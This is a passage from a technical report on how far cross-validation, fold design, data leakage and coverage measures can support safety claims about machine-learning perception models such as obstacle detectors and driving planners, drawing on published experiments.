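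Cross-validation coverage of the sites in the data is 100%, but the folds test the model on only 13 of the 20 combinations of site and condition, or 65%. The operational design domain (ODD) lists snow, but the data contain no images of it. Rearranging the folds cannot test the model on snow, so the developers have to collect or simulate such images.

The night-rain column has a less obvious gap. All 40 images come from the motorway, so the only model tested on them was trained on the other three sites, which have no images of rain at night. The other three models were trained on these images, but their test sets contained no night rain. The 30% error rate therefore describes a model trained without night-rain images, whereas the final model will be trained on all 40.

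The motorway appears to be the hardest site because of its night-rain images. Without them, its error rate would be 1.9%, the same as the harbour's. The developers cannot tell whether rain at night is difficult everywhere or only on this motorway until they have night-rain images from a second site. At the village, the error rate on dry nights is 10%, compared with 2.4% at the other sites. The difference could be due to missing street lamps, or to chance if the 60 images came from only a few drives. The table has no column for overturned lorries because nobody listed them.

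### Which model the score describes

The average across folds describes the model-building procedure, not the final model that developers release, as *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* cautions. *Estimating misclassification error* concludes that using cross-validation to estimate the error of a single trained classifier is "problematic and should not be attempted".

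Bates and colleagues analyze cross-validation for ordinary linear regression. The model's true error depends on its fitted coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the labels and the fitted values. If the label noise is normally distributed with constant variance, the coefficients and residuals are statistically independent for fixed inputs. The estimate therefore contains no information about whether this training set produced a good or a bad model. Developers would learn just as much about their model by cross-validating a second data set with the same inputs and freshly drawn labels.

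In simulations of logistic regression, a classification method, Bates and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the model's true error. The difference between one model's error and the average across training sets matters less for simple models with plenty of data, because different training sets then produce nearly the same model. It may still matter for rare failures, since two neural networks with the same overall error rate can differ on a few unusual images.

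Proving something about a training procedure is also much harder than proving it about a trained model. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) considers tests that run a procedure on data and examine the results, including cross-validation. The tests must be valid for every procedure and every data distribution. Suppose developers have 10,000 images, train on 9,000 at a time, and want to confirm that their procedure's average error rate is below 1 in 1,000, with at most a 5% risk of confirming it wrongly. The paper's theorem implies that even if the procedure always produces perfect models, such a test would confirm that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 only about 5.01% of the time.

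A training procedure could produce a perfect model from 999 training sets in 1,000 and a useless one from the last, giving an average error rate of 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, ruling this out would take about 3,000 separate training sets, or 27 million images. Few real procedures are so erratic, and developers could try to exclude such cases by assuming stability, which means that small changes to the training data hardly affect the result. But Luo and Barber prove that this assumption helps only when it is strong enough to make every training set lead to a nearly equally good model. A safety case concerns one trained model, and a held-out test set is sufficient to evaluate that.

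### How uncertain the score is

The usual confidence intervals are too narrow because the errors on the *n* held-out images are correlated. Images in one fold share a model, and images in different folds have models with overlapping training data. If *a*₁ is the variance of one error, *a*₂ the covariance of two errors in the same fold and *a*₃ the covariance of two errors in different folds, the variance of the average is

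[*a*₁ + (*n*/*k* − 1) *a*₂ + (*n* − *n*/*k*) *a*₃] / *n*

The usual formula keeps only *a*₁/*n*. In the simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 observations, this made the variance 2.65 times too small.

Developers cannot simply estimate the missing terms from the same run. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every data distribution. The difficulty is visible in estimators built from products of two errors:

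1. Let μ be the expected error. An error multiplied by itself has an expected value of *a*₁ + μ². For two errors in the same fold it is *a*₂ + μ², and for two errors in different folds it is *a*₃ + μ².
2. The formula above multiplies *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ by weights that add up to 1. Giving the three kinds of product the same weights therefore yields the variance plus μ².
3. To remove μ², developers would have to know the expected error exactly, but that is the quantity they are trying to estimate.

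A single cross-validation run cannot distinguish a good training procedure from a lucky data set, because either could make all ten folds score well.

Bates and colleagues get around this by using many runs. Their remedy, which they call nested cross-validation, measures how far cross-validation misses on fresh data:

1. Divide the data into ten folds and set one aside.
2. Cross-validate on the other nine folds to get an estimated error.
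3. Train a model on all nine folds and measure its error on the fold set aside.
4. Square the difference between the two figures, and subtract the part due to chance variation in the small outer fold.
5. Repeat for each outer fold and for many random divisions of the data, then average the results.

Nested cross-validation estimates the mean squared error of ordinary cross-validation for a slightly smaller data set, and a small correction adjusts the estimate to the full size. In simulations with 1,000 features, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 21% to 30% of the time with the usual formula and 8% to 13% of the time with the nested method. The nested intervals were 1.5 to 1.8 times as wide as the usual ones. Bates and colleagues used 200 random divisions of the data, each requiring 100 trained models, which is feasible for a small regression but not for a large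 neural network.

The impossibility theorem also does not rule out methods that rely on extra assumptions. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) reviews proofs that, for sufficiently stable procedures, the cross-validation score approximately follows a normal distribution in large samples, which makes valid confidence intervals possible. Bates and colleagues caution that stability may fail with small samples or many features. Those are the conditions in which developers most need cross-validation.

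Using more folds does not solve the problem. According to *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026), each data point affects the score both as a test case and as training data for other test cases. The paper derives an exact formula for the variance of the score, and the main part of that variance does not depend on the number of folds, *k*. This assumes that data points affect the score mostly individually, not in combination.

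*Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2026) shows how badly cross-validation can perform without that assumption, using a model that ignores its inputs and predicts the most common label in its training data. Suppose the labels are 100 coin tosses, so the true error rate is 50%, and the tosses happen to split evenly. Leaving out one head leaves a majority of tails, and vice versa, so every prediction is wrong and leave-one-out cross-validation gives an error rate of 100%. An even split occurs about 8% of the time, often enough to make the mean squared error of the cross-validation estimate about nine times that of an independent test on 100 tosses.

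More generally, Nachum and colleagues prove that for any procedure that minimises its training error, the worst-case mean squared error is at least of order √*k*/*n*, compared with order 1/*n* for an independent test set. Real detectors may do much better than this worst case, but developers who treat *n* held-out results as *n* independent tests need to show that their detector does.

### Why ten folds are not one test of 10,000 images

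Suppose ten-fold cross-validation on 10,000 independent images produces no errors. Applying the rule of three to the pooled result does not justify claiming that the final model's failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, because the rule applies to one fixed model. Cross-validation tested ten models on 1,000 images each and did not test the final model. The ten models also resemble each other, since any two of them share 8,000 of their 9,000 training images.

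Each fold provides a valid random test of its own model, with a 95% limit of 3 in 1,000. If the developers want all ten limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each must hold with 99.5% confidence, and the limit becomes 5.3 in 1,000. This is nearly 18 times the figure they hoped to claim, and they can apply it to the final model only by assuming that training on the last 1,000 images does no harm. That assumption is usually plausible for average error, but it does not hold for every algorithm. A proof in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses a contrived algorithm that always becomes less accurate when it receives one more data point.

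Developers could avoid the assumption by releasing one of the ten fold models, with its limit of 3 in 1,000. They could also set aside a test set before cross-validating, as the European aviation guidance requires.

### Choosing a model on the same folds

Developers usually run cross-validation more than once to compare network designs, image sizes and training settings, then keep the version with the best score. That score is biased because it is partly due to luck. For example, a model that fails on 3 in 1,000 images has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 random tests. If developers try 20 such models and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The bias is smaller when the models fail on the same images, but it does not disappear.

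Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, studied this bias using random data in which the two classes did not differ, so no classifier could do better than guessing. They chose each classifier's settings by minimising its cross-validation error, then compared that error with the error on independent test data. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits them with showing how over-optimistic the selected model's cross-validation score can be in practice. A larger search makes this worse. In *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025), a bound on the true error includes a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so adding candidates can lower the best cross-validation error while loosening the bound.

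The remedy shares the name nested cross-validation with the method of Bates and colleagues but has a different purpose. An inner set of folds chooses the settings, and an outer set tests the resulting model on data not used in that choice. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) describes a recent application with five outer and five inner folds. With ten outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate settings, developers must train 10 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 1,010 models.

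Baygin and colleagues add two conditions. Both the inner and outer folds must keep images from the same drive or patient together, because otherwise the inner search may select settings that exploit the similarity between those images. Developers must also not base their choices on the outer results. If they redesign the detector after a poor outer score and run the same folds again, the outer folds become part of the selection. When both conditions are met, the outer score describes the whole procedure of searching and training, but the final model has still not been tested separately.

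### Leaving a condition out or spreading it across folds

In the table above, rain at night appeared only in the motorway fold. The developers could instead divide the 40 images among all four folds, keeping each drive together. Every model would then train on about 30 of them and be tested on about ten. This tests interpolation, or performance on new examples of a familiar condition. Holding out all 40 at once tests extrapolation, or performance on a condition absent from the training data.

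| Fold design | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Drives from each site and condition spread over all folds | The training procedure works for new drives at these sites in these conditions |
| One whole site held out at a time | It works at new sites that resemble the ones sampled |
| One whole condition held out at a time | Performance stays tolerable in certain conditions absent from the training data |

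An error rate from one design is evidence only for the claim in the same row. If the final model trains on rain at night, its expected performance in those conditions is closer to the result from spread folds, and the 30% error rate is probably too pessimistic. If the vehicle will enter a new city, the result from spread folds is probably too optimistic. Baygin and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of result for medical models that may be used in new hospitals, and warn against averaging them because they describe different uses.

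*Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents that operate microscopes, by holding out either new configurations of familiar tasks or whole tasks. In environmental mapping, *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) treats interpolation and extrapolation as two ends of a continuum. It recommends choosing folds to suit the area where the model will be used, for example by roughly matching the distances between held-out points and their nearest training points to those expected in use. This requires developers to know where they will use the model. *Cross-validation is Insufficient for Model Validation* warns that cross-validation cannot detect a wrong choice of grouping.

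Holding out whole groups also reduces the number of tests. Baygin and colleagues point out that 10,000 images from three hospitals provide only three tests of performance at a new hospital. Even if the differences between fold models did not matter, three successes would be compatible with failure at up to 63% of hospitals, and ten successes with failure at up to 26%. These limits assume that the tested hospitals are a random sample of those where the model will be used.

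Even this weak limit is unavailable for operating conditions. Developers hold out night, rain and fog because they thought of them, so these are not a random sample of the conditions nobody listed. A detector that copes with fog after training only in clear weather has shown some robustness, but this is little evidence of how it will respond to an overturned lorry.

### Prediction intervals from folds

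Cross-validation can also supply the margin around a single prediction, such as a distance. For margins centred on the final model's prediction, Barber and colleagues construct a case in which the interval never contains the true value. Their alternative, CV+, uses the fold models themselves:

1. Run *k*-fold cross-validation and record the size of the error on each held-out image.
2. For a new image, obtain a prediction from each of the *k* models.
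3. Pair every recorded error with the prediction of the model that made it. If that model predicts 41 metres and the recorded error was three metres, this gives a lower value of 38 and an upper value of 44.
4. For a 95% target, start the interval at the point that 5% of the lower values fall below, and end it at the point that 95% of the upper values do not exceed.

For a target of 1 − α, CV+ guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α, minus a small correction. With ten folds, 10,000 images and a 95% target, the guaranteed coverage is 89.8%. The guarantee holds for any type of model, provided the images are drawn independently from the input distribution. Barber and colleagues also construct an example in which coverage falls close to 1 − 2α, so a better proof could not remove the factor of two. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) reports that in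 practice CV+ typically comes close to its target or exceeds it. CV+ avoids the problem of the untested final model because the system keeps using the fold models, but the system has to run all ten of them for every image.

The guarantee is an average over possible training sets and over all inputs in use. In the pedestrian example, wet roads at night made up 5% of driving, so intervals that missed the true distance in every image from those conditions, but contained it in all other images, would still have 95% coverage. Overturned lorries appear in 1 in 10,000 images, so missing the true distance in all of those images would lower overall coverage by only 0.01 percentage points.

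Developers could calculate the margins separately for each condition, using only the errors recorded under that condition. For a 95% target, the CV+ formula then needs at least 19 held-out images of the condition to give a finite interval.

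## Experiments: how the choice of folds changes the result

Researchers have tested models on the same data with each person's or place's data spread across the folds, and again with all of it held out together. The two results often differ by far more than the usual margin of error, and researchers disagree about which one to believe.

### Folds by record and by person

In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) used data from smartphones that 30 people carried while walking, climbing or descending stairs, sitting, standing and lying down. Each of the 10,299 records summarised 2.56 seconds of movement. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify the activity.

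Record-wise folds, which divide the records at random, gave an error rate of about 2% regardless of the number of people or folds. Subject-wise folds, which keep each person's records together, gave an error rate of 27% with two people, falling to about 7% with 30 people and 30 folds. A developer relying on the record-wise figure would therefore expect less than a third of the errors that the subject-wise test found on new people.

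A hypothetical example in the paper explains the gap. Two healthy people walk at constant speeds of 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed predicts the disease poorly here, so subject-wise folds give roughly 50% accuracy. With record-wise folds and ten records per person, a model can score 100% by learning to match each test record to the same person's other records, which is much easier than diagnosing the disease.

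To find out which estimate was more accurate, Saeb and colleagues simulated data for 4 to 32 people, half of them ill, and measured each model's true error on ten new simulated people. Estimates from subject-wise folds were close to the true error, while those from record-wise folds were far too low. The gap shrank as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to tell apart, but it did not disappear.

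They also reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions, and 28 of them used record-wise folds. Among the 47 studies that reported usable figures, the median error was 5.6% with record-wise folds and 13.0% with subject-wise folds. The studies had different patients and tasks, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, another review, describes two studies in which the same participant's records could be in both the training and test data.

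### The objection to subject-wise folds

Max Little, a mathematician who reviewed the paper before publication, explained his disagreement in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. He describes a population in which each person's records form a cluster, but every record is an independent draw from the mixture of clusters. A random split gives training and test sets with the same distribution, as cross-validation assumes. Holding out a person removes a whole cluster from training, so the two distributions differ and the error estimate may be too high. In data from a speech study of Parkinson's disease, he found such clustering but almost no correlation between successive records from the same person.

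Little also argues that changing the folds does not fix a model that relies on the wrong features. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can detect age instead of disease and still pass a subject-wise test.

Saeb and colleagues replied that a diagnostic tool will be used on new patients, so it should be tested on new patients. They wrote that with record-wise folds and few participants, a model could appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, agreed that the intended use should determine the folds. A model that forecasts the condition of a known patient can be trained on that patient's earlier records if it is tested on later ones.

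Little's mixture describes a system that will keep receiving records from the same people. A new patient adds a new cluster, and only subject-wise folds simulate this. His point about age still holds, as does his suggestion to run both designs and investigate any large difference, which may mean that the model is identifying individuals.

### Random and spatial folds for a forest map

A similar dispute concerns maps. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) studied a random forest that predicts forest biomass, the weight of trees above ground, in central Africa. Their data came from logging inventories of 11.8 million trees in five countries. They averaged the measurements over one-kilometre squares and kept 28,225 of them. The model predicted the biomass of each square from 36 variables, including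 climate, terrain, soil and satellite reflectance.

| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 spatial folds | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the average everywhere | – | 82.0 |

R² is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, so 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Each spatial fold held out a cluster of squares up to 150 km across. With these folds, using all 36 variables reduced the error by only 5% compared with predicting the average everywhere.

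The difference arises because squares up to about 120 km apart tend to have similar biomass. Ploton and colleagues also tested the model after removing all training squares within a chosen distance of each test square. R² was 0.50 with no gap, about 0.15 with a gap of 50 km, and almost zero beyond 100 km. A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the full model. The environmental and satellite variables were also enough to locate a square to within about 25 km, so the full model probably used them largely as a substitute for coordinates.

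### The case for a probability sample

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reject spatial folds altogether. They define a map's accuracy by its average error over all its squares. They argue that the right test is a probability sample, in which every square has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Sampling theory guarantees that such a sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average error, even if neighbouring squares are alike. Some test squares will be close to training squares, which is correct because parts of the map are too.

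Spatial folds leave out those nearby squares, so they measure the error only in places far from the training squares. They also remove whole environments from the training data, which forces the model to extrapolate more than it would in use. Wadoux and colleagues see no way to keep test squares far from training squares without causing this extrapolation.

The experiment testing this argument used an area of the Amazon basin measuring 928 by 1,642 km. An existing biomass map was treated as the truth, so a model's true error could be calculated. Each run involved drawing 500 training squares, building a random forest and estimating its error in several ways. There were 500 runs for each of three arrangements of the training squares.

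| Error estimate | Training squares evenly spaced or random | Training squares clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random sample of 500 squares | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Random folds | Nearly unbiased | Too optimistic |
| Spatial folds | Too pessimistic | Too pessimistic |
| Single test squares with a 350 km gap | Far too pessimistic | Far too pessimistic |

The R² of 0.53 for central Africa remains doubtful despite these results, because the logging inventories there are heavily clustered, and random folds were too optimistic for clustered data in the Amazon experiment as well. In their test with gaps, Ploton and colleagues also guarded against extrapolation by discarding any test square whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data. But their near-zero R² applies to places more than 100 km from any measurement, and a map that includes many closer places would be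 more accurate on average.

*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* repeated the Amazon experiment with two more arrangements, one of which involved mapping a region with no training squares. Folds that matched the distances between training squares and the places to be mapped gave reliable estimates, except in the new region, where even spatial folds gave overly optimistic estimates. The paper recommends limiting accuracy claims to the "area of applicability", where conditions are about as similar to the training data as the held-out data were in cross-validation.

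### What the dispute means for an ODD

An operational design domain (ODD) can include both familiar and unfamiliar places, and the choice of folds determines which of these cross-validation measures. Suppose 80% of a vehicle's driving will be on roads in the training data, where its detector misses 1% of obstacles, and 20% on other roads, where it misses 5%. The overall miss rate will be 1.8%. Cross-validation will give about 1% if each road's images are spread across the folds, and about 5% if whole roads are held out. Developers could weight the two results by 80% and 20% to get 1.8%, but only if they know those shares.

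Random folds are reasonable when the training data are a random sample of the operational design domain (ODD), and grouped folds are reasonable when the model will mostly be used on new roads, sites or patients.

Developers could avoid choosing folds by testing on a probability sample. They would list the roads and hours in the ODD, draw from the list at random, and test the released model on those roads at those hours. This removes bias, but rare failures still require many tests. By the rule of three, 500 independent tests without a failure, as many as in the Amazon samples, would rule out only failure rates above 0.6%.

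### Driving scores on familiar roads

Similar experiments on driving data have found large effects. In NAVSIM, a widely used test of models that plan a car's path directly from sensor data, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, re-split the data so that training and test scenes came from separate parts of the same four cities, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%. They trained each model separately on the original and geographic training sets and compared the results on 7,941 scenes that were in neither. The original training set, unlike the geographic one, often included other drives past the same places.

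The score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises leaving the road, collisions, near-collisions and slow progress.

| Model | Original split | Geographic split | Drop | Scenes scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 5.4% → 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 12.1% → 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 2.7% → 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras or other outside sensors) | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 28.4% → 30.1% |

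Complete failures nearly doubled for two of the models, although scores dropped by only a few points on average. Ego-MLP uses only the car's own motion and cannot recognise a place, so its smaller drop indicates how much of the change could come from other differences between the training sets. DiffusionDrive's score dropped by 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed in the same direction and by 0.7 points elsewhere, which is strong evidence that the model had memorised places.

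The comparison depended on testing the models on the same scenes. When Poh and colleagues scored each model on its own test set instead, Latent TransFuser lost only 0.3 points and Ego-MLP gained 2.3, because the two test sets contained different mixtures of scenes.

Löwens and colleagues had suggested that memorised places were unlikely to explain driving scores. When they removed Pittsburgh from the training data, DrivoR's score did not drop on a test that included computer-generated views. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models on recorded scenes, and both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. Poh and colleagues did not test whether overlap still affects scores when generated views are included.

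Models that draw a map of the road around the car show even larger differences. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that separating training and test locations lowered mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100, by an average of more than 35 points on the nuScenes data set, from Boston and Singapore, and 12 points on the Argoverse 2 data set. The model in *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which adds aerial images, scored 90.1 on nuScenes scenes inside the training area and 39.3 on scenes outside it when it mapped an area of 100 by 50 metres.

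If a taxi service operates only on roads in its training data, familiarity with those roads is a legitimate advantage, and the original split may be closer to actual use. The developers would still need to test changed layouts, such as roadworks, because a model that relies on a memorised layout may keep predicting it after the road has changed.

### How much leakage inflates results

Data leakage occurs when a model looks better in testing because it had information that would be unavailable in use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from 17 fields that together found leakage in 294 papers. Princeton University's updated list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These counts are lower bounds and do not show what share of all papers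 had leakage.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage:

- Four come from poor separation of the data: having no test set, preparing training and test data together, using test data to select the input variables, and leaving duplicates in both sets.
- One comes from an input that gives away the answer, such as using blood-pressure medication to predict high blood pressure.
- Three come from test data that do not match the claim: training on data from after the test period, putting related samples in both sets, and testing on a biased selection of cases.

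Record-wise folds can put samples from the same patient in both the training and test sets. This is leakage if the model is claimed to work for new patients, but it may be legitimate if the claim covers only patients already in the training data.

Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars, all with complete code and data available, to measure how leakage affected published conclusions. Four of the papers claimed that complex machine-learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression, and all four contained leakage. Correcting it eliminated the advantage in three papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

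In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured several kinds of leakage by deliberately introducing them into cross-validation on up to 2,047 tabular data sets.

| Error introduced | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling or encoding all the data before splitting | Less than 0.005 |
| Using test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Choosing among model configurations by test score | 0.040 |
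| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |

A random seed sets the chance elements of training, such as a model's starting values. The gain from choosing the best seed disappeared by about 5,000 examples. On 14 data sets with real timestamps, random folds raised AUC by an average of 0.023 because they mixed past and future data. Assessors should therefore worry more about how developers chose the model and the split than about scaling, at least for data of this kind. Roth leaves open whether the same ranking holds for images or for data grouped by person or place.

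### Models with the same score

Cross-validation can fail to distinguish a reliable model from an unreliable one even when the folds match the intended use and are free of leakage. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores. They show that such models can behave very differently under new conditions, using examples from image recognition, medical imaging, language processing, health records and genetics.

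Suppose developers train an obstacle detector ten times with different random seeds, and every version finds 99% of the vehicles in held-out daytime images. Some versions may rely on a vehicle's outline and others on the shadow beneath it. Outlines and shadows nearly always appear together in these images, so no choice of folds will distinguish the two kinds of detector. On an overcast day, when shadows are faint, half the versions might fail.

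Developers can look for this problem by training several versions and testing them all on images where the two cues do not occur together. If the results vary widely, the held-out score is a poor basis for choosing which version to release. Holding out a whole condition can also help, but only if the data already contain a condition that separates the cues.

### Average errors and rare failures

Comparing fold designs works well for detecting bias in an average error, because the people and places a model has memorised affect a large share of the test cases, but a rare failure mode affects too few cases to change the comparison. Failing completely in one scene in 10,000 lowers a driving model's expected score by at most 0.01 points, whereas the geographic split lowered the scores of the sensor-based models by 3.4 to 6.1 points. Even if the 7,941 scenes were independent random draws, there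 would be a 45% chance that none contained the failure.

The civil war papers show that a held-out test may reveal little about rare events. One model without leakage had an AUC of 0.85 on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95. Adding thousands of peaceful cases would hardly narrow that range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 11 outbreaks.

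## Experiments: whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults

If coverage is to serve as a verification criterion, a test set with high coverage should expose more faults than one of the same size with low coverage. Larger test sets usually have higher coverage and contain more failures, even if coverage has nothing to do with where the model fails. For example, if a digit classifier is wrong on 1.5% of images, a random test set of 1,000 images will contain about 15 failures, while one of 10,000 will contain about 150 and also fill more cells of any grid. A fair experiment therefore compares test sets of equal size, or compares failure rates instead of counts.

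One fault can also cause many failures. For example, a model may misclassify 50 photographs of overturned lorries because of a single fault. Most of the experiments below count misclassified images, so they may overstate how many separate faults a test set reveals.

### Coverage measured with an autoencoder

Dola and colleagues first tested whether Input Distribution Coverage, their measure based on a variational autoencoder, responds to the variety of images in a test set or just to their number. They used computer-generated pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts whose size, rotation and position were known. Images showing shapes in two of the six sizes covered about 61% of the three-way combinations. Adding about 12,000 images of shapes in a third size raised coverage to 71%, whereas adding about 221,000 more images of shapes in the first two sizes raised it only to 63%. Variety had the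 larger effect in 585 of 750 such comparisons. Rotation was an exception, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

To test whether coverage also correlates with failures, they used three classifiers each for handwritten digits, fashion items and small colour photographs. They divided each of the autoencoder's coordinates into 20 intervals and built 20 test sets per coordinate. The first set held the test images from the first interval, and each later set added the images from the next interval, so the last set held every image. The rank correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified images was between 0.99 and 1. It was 1 when they repeated the experiment with ImageNet, which contains photographs of 1,000 kinds of object.

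This design makes such a high correlation almost inevitable. Each test set contains all the images from the previous one plus more, so neither the coverage nor the number of failures can fall. The number of images would correlate with failures just as well. The number of failures kept rising as new intervals were added, which shows that failures occurred throughout the learned space, but not that coverage predicts failures among test sets of the same size.

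In the same paper, Dola and colleagues also compared coverage with the results of mutation testing, which relates more directly to faults. In mutation testing, engineers deliberately create faulty versions of a program and measure how well the tests expose them. Dola and colleagues used DeepCrime, a tool that creates faulty networks by interfering with their training. They split the digit and fashion test sets by content and compared each part's coverage with its mutation score, which is higher when the tests expose more of the faulty networks.

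| Test set | Coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Digits tilted left | 36% | 100% |
| Digits tilted right | 33% | 93% |
| All digits | 59% | 100% |
| Footwear and bags | 25% | 92% |
| Clothing | 37% | 81% |
| All fashion images | 57% | 100% |

The clothing images had higher coverage than the footwear and bags, and there were more of them, since clothing makes up six of the ten categories, but they exposed fewer of the faulty networks. Of the two sets of digits, the one with higher coverage exposed more. Dola and colleagues conclude that mutation testing is insensitive to variety in the inputs. The fashion results could equally mean that their coverage measure is a poor guide to planted faults, but two pairs of test sets are too few to tell which explanation is right.

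The score also depends on the autoencoder. When Dola and colleagues gave the same random test sets to different autoencoders, those with the most informative coordinates produced the highest coverage. The filter that discards unrealistic images also affects the score. Three filters accepted 1,686, 1,845 and 1,628 of the same 2,000 generated images. The experiment on misclassified images did not use a filter, so it cannot show whether filtering helps or whether it hides failures. To compare coverage between test sets, developers would have to choose one autoencoder and one filter beforehand and use them throughout.

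### Images with unfamiliar combinations

Set-difference coverage, which compares the combinations in one data set with those in another, has been tested more directly. Lanus and colleagues introduced the measure in 2021. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) reports their finding that a data set with greater coverage led to a better model. That finding concerns training data, but a later experiment looked at test images.

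Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a network on 9,000 upright images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then tested it on 10,000 images at each of six angles of rotation, which kept the size of the test set fixed. They described each image by four factors:

- the digit;
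- whether the digit contains a closed loop;
- the average pixel value, in four ranges;
- the image's position in an autoencoder's latent space, which they divided into 25 regions.

Each image contains six pairs of values. As the rotation angle increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, and the share of the upright images' pairs that were missing from the rotated images rose from 4% to 28%. The share of the rotated images' pairs that were missing from the upright images is the more natural sign of unfamiliar inputs, but it stayed between 5% and 10% with no clear trend. Six angles are very few data points, and rotation could have independently caused both the fall in accuracy and the rise in missing pairs.

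Comparing images at the same angle is more informative. Cody and colleagues called an image uncovered if at least one of its six pairs was absent from the upright images.

| Rotation | Uncovered images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 375 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 2,126 | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 2,547 | 24% | 9% |
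| 90° | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

The network did worse on uncovered images than on covered ones at every angle. The comparison uses rates, so the different group sizes cannot explain the gap. Of the experiments described here, this one gives the best evidence that coverage can help identify where a model fails.

However, most of the failures at small angles were in covered images. At 15 degrees, the network misclassified about 30 of the 161 uncovered images and about 390 of the 9,839 covered ones. A developer who tested only the uncovered images would see a failure rate nearly five times that of the covered images, but would find less than a tenth of the failures. The developer would also have to label the images before sorting them into covered and uncovered, because the digit is one of the factors.

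The result also depends on a strict definition of "uncovered". Cody and colleagues tried a looser definition, which counted every image in a latent region as uncovered if the region contained any uncovered image. The gap shrank to four percentage points at 15 degrees, and at 75 and 90 degrees the network did slightly better on the uncovered images. Leakage may also be a problem. The rotated images came from the same 10,000 digits as the upright ones, so most of the test images were apparently rotated copies of training images.

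Another comparison used training sets of different sizes. One network was trained on 9,000 images at 15 degrees, and another on 12,000 images at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. On test images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the first network had an overall accuracy of about 73% and the second about 85%. The second training set left 232 test images uncovered, compared with 1,337 for the first, but it was also a third larger and included one of the test angles. Either of these other differences could account for much of the improvement.

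### When failures form the smaller group

Cody and Freeman looked for a more general pattern in six public data sets, which describe wines, rice grains, yeast proteins, cars, tumours and a balance scale. They trained three kinds of classifier on ten random splits of each data set, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. They separated the test points that a classifier got right from those it got wrong, and calculated what share of the training data's combinations was missing from each group. They reasoned that coverage predicts errors better when the difference between the two shares is larger.

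The difference was clear in all but one case. Transforming the data so that classes lay further apart increased the difference in 10 of 18 combinations of data set and *t*, the number of factors combined, but reduced it in all three combinations for the rice data. The algorithms learned the transformations from all the data, including the labels of the test points, so the transformations were not independent of the test.

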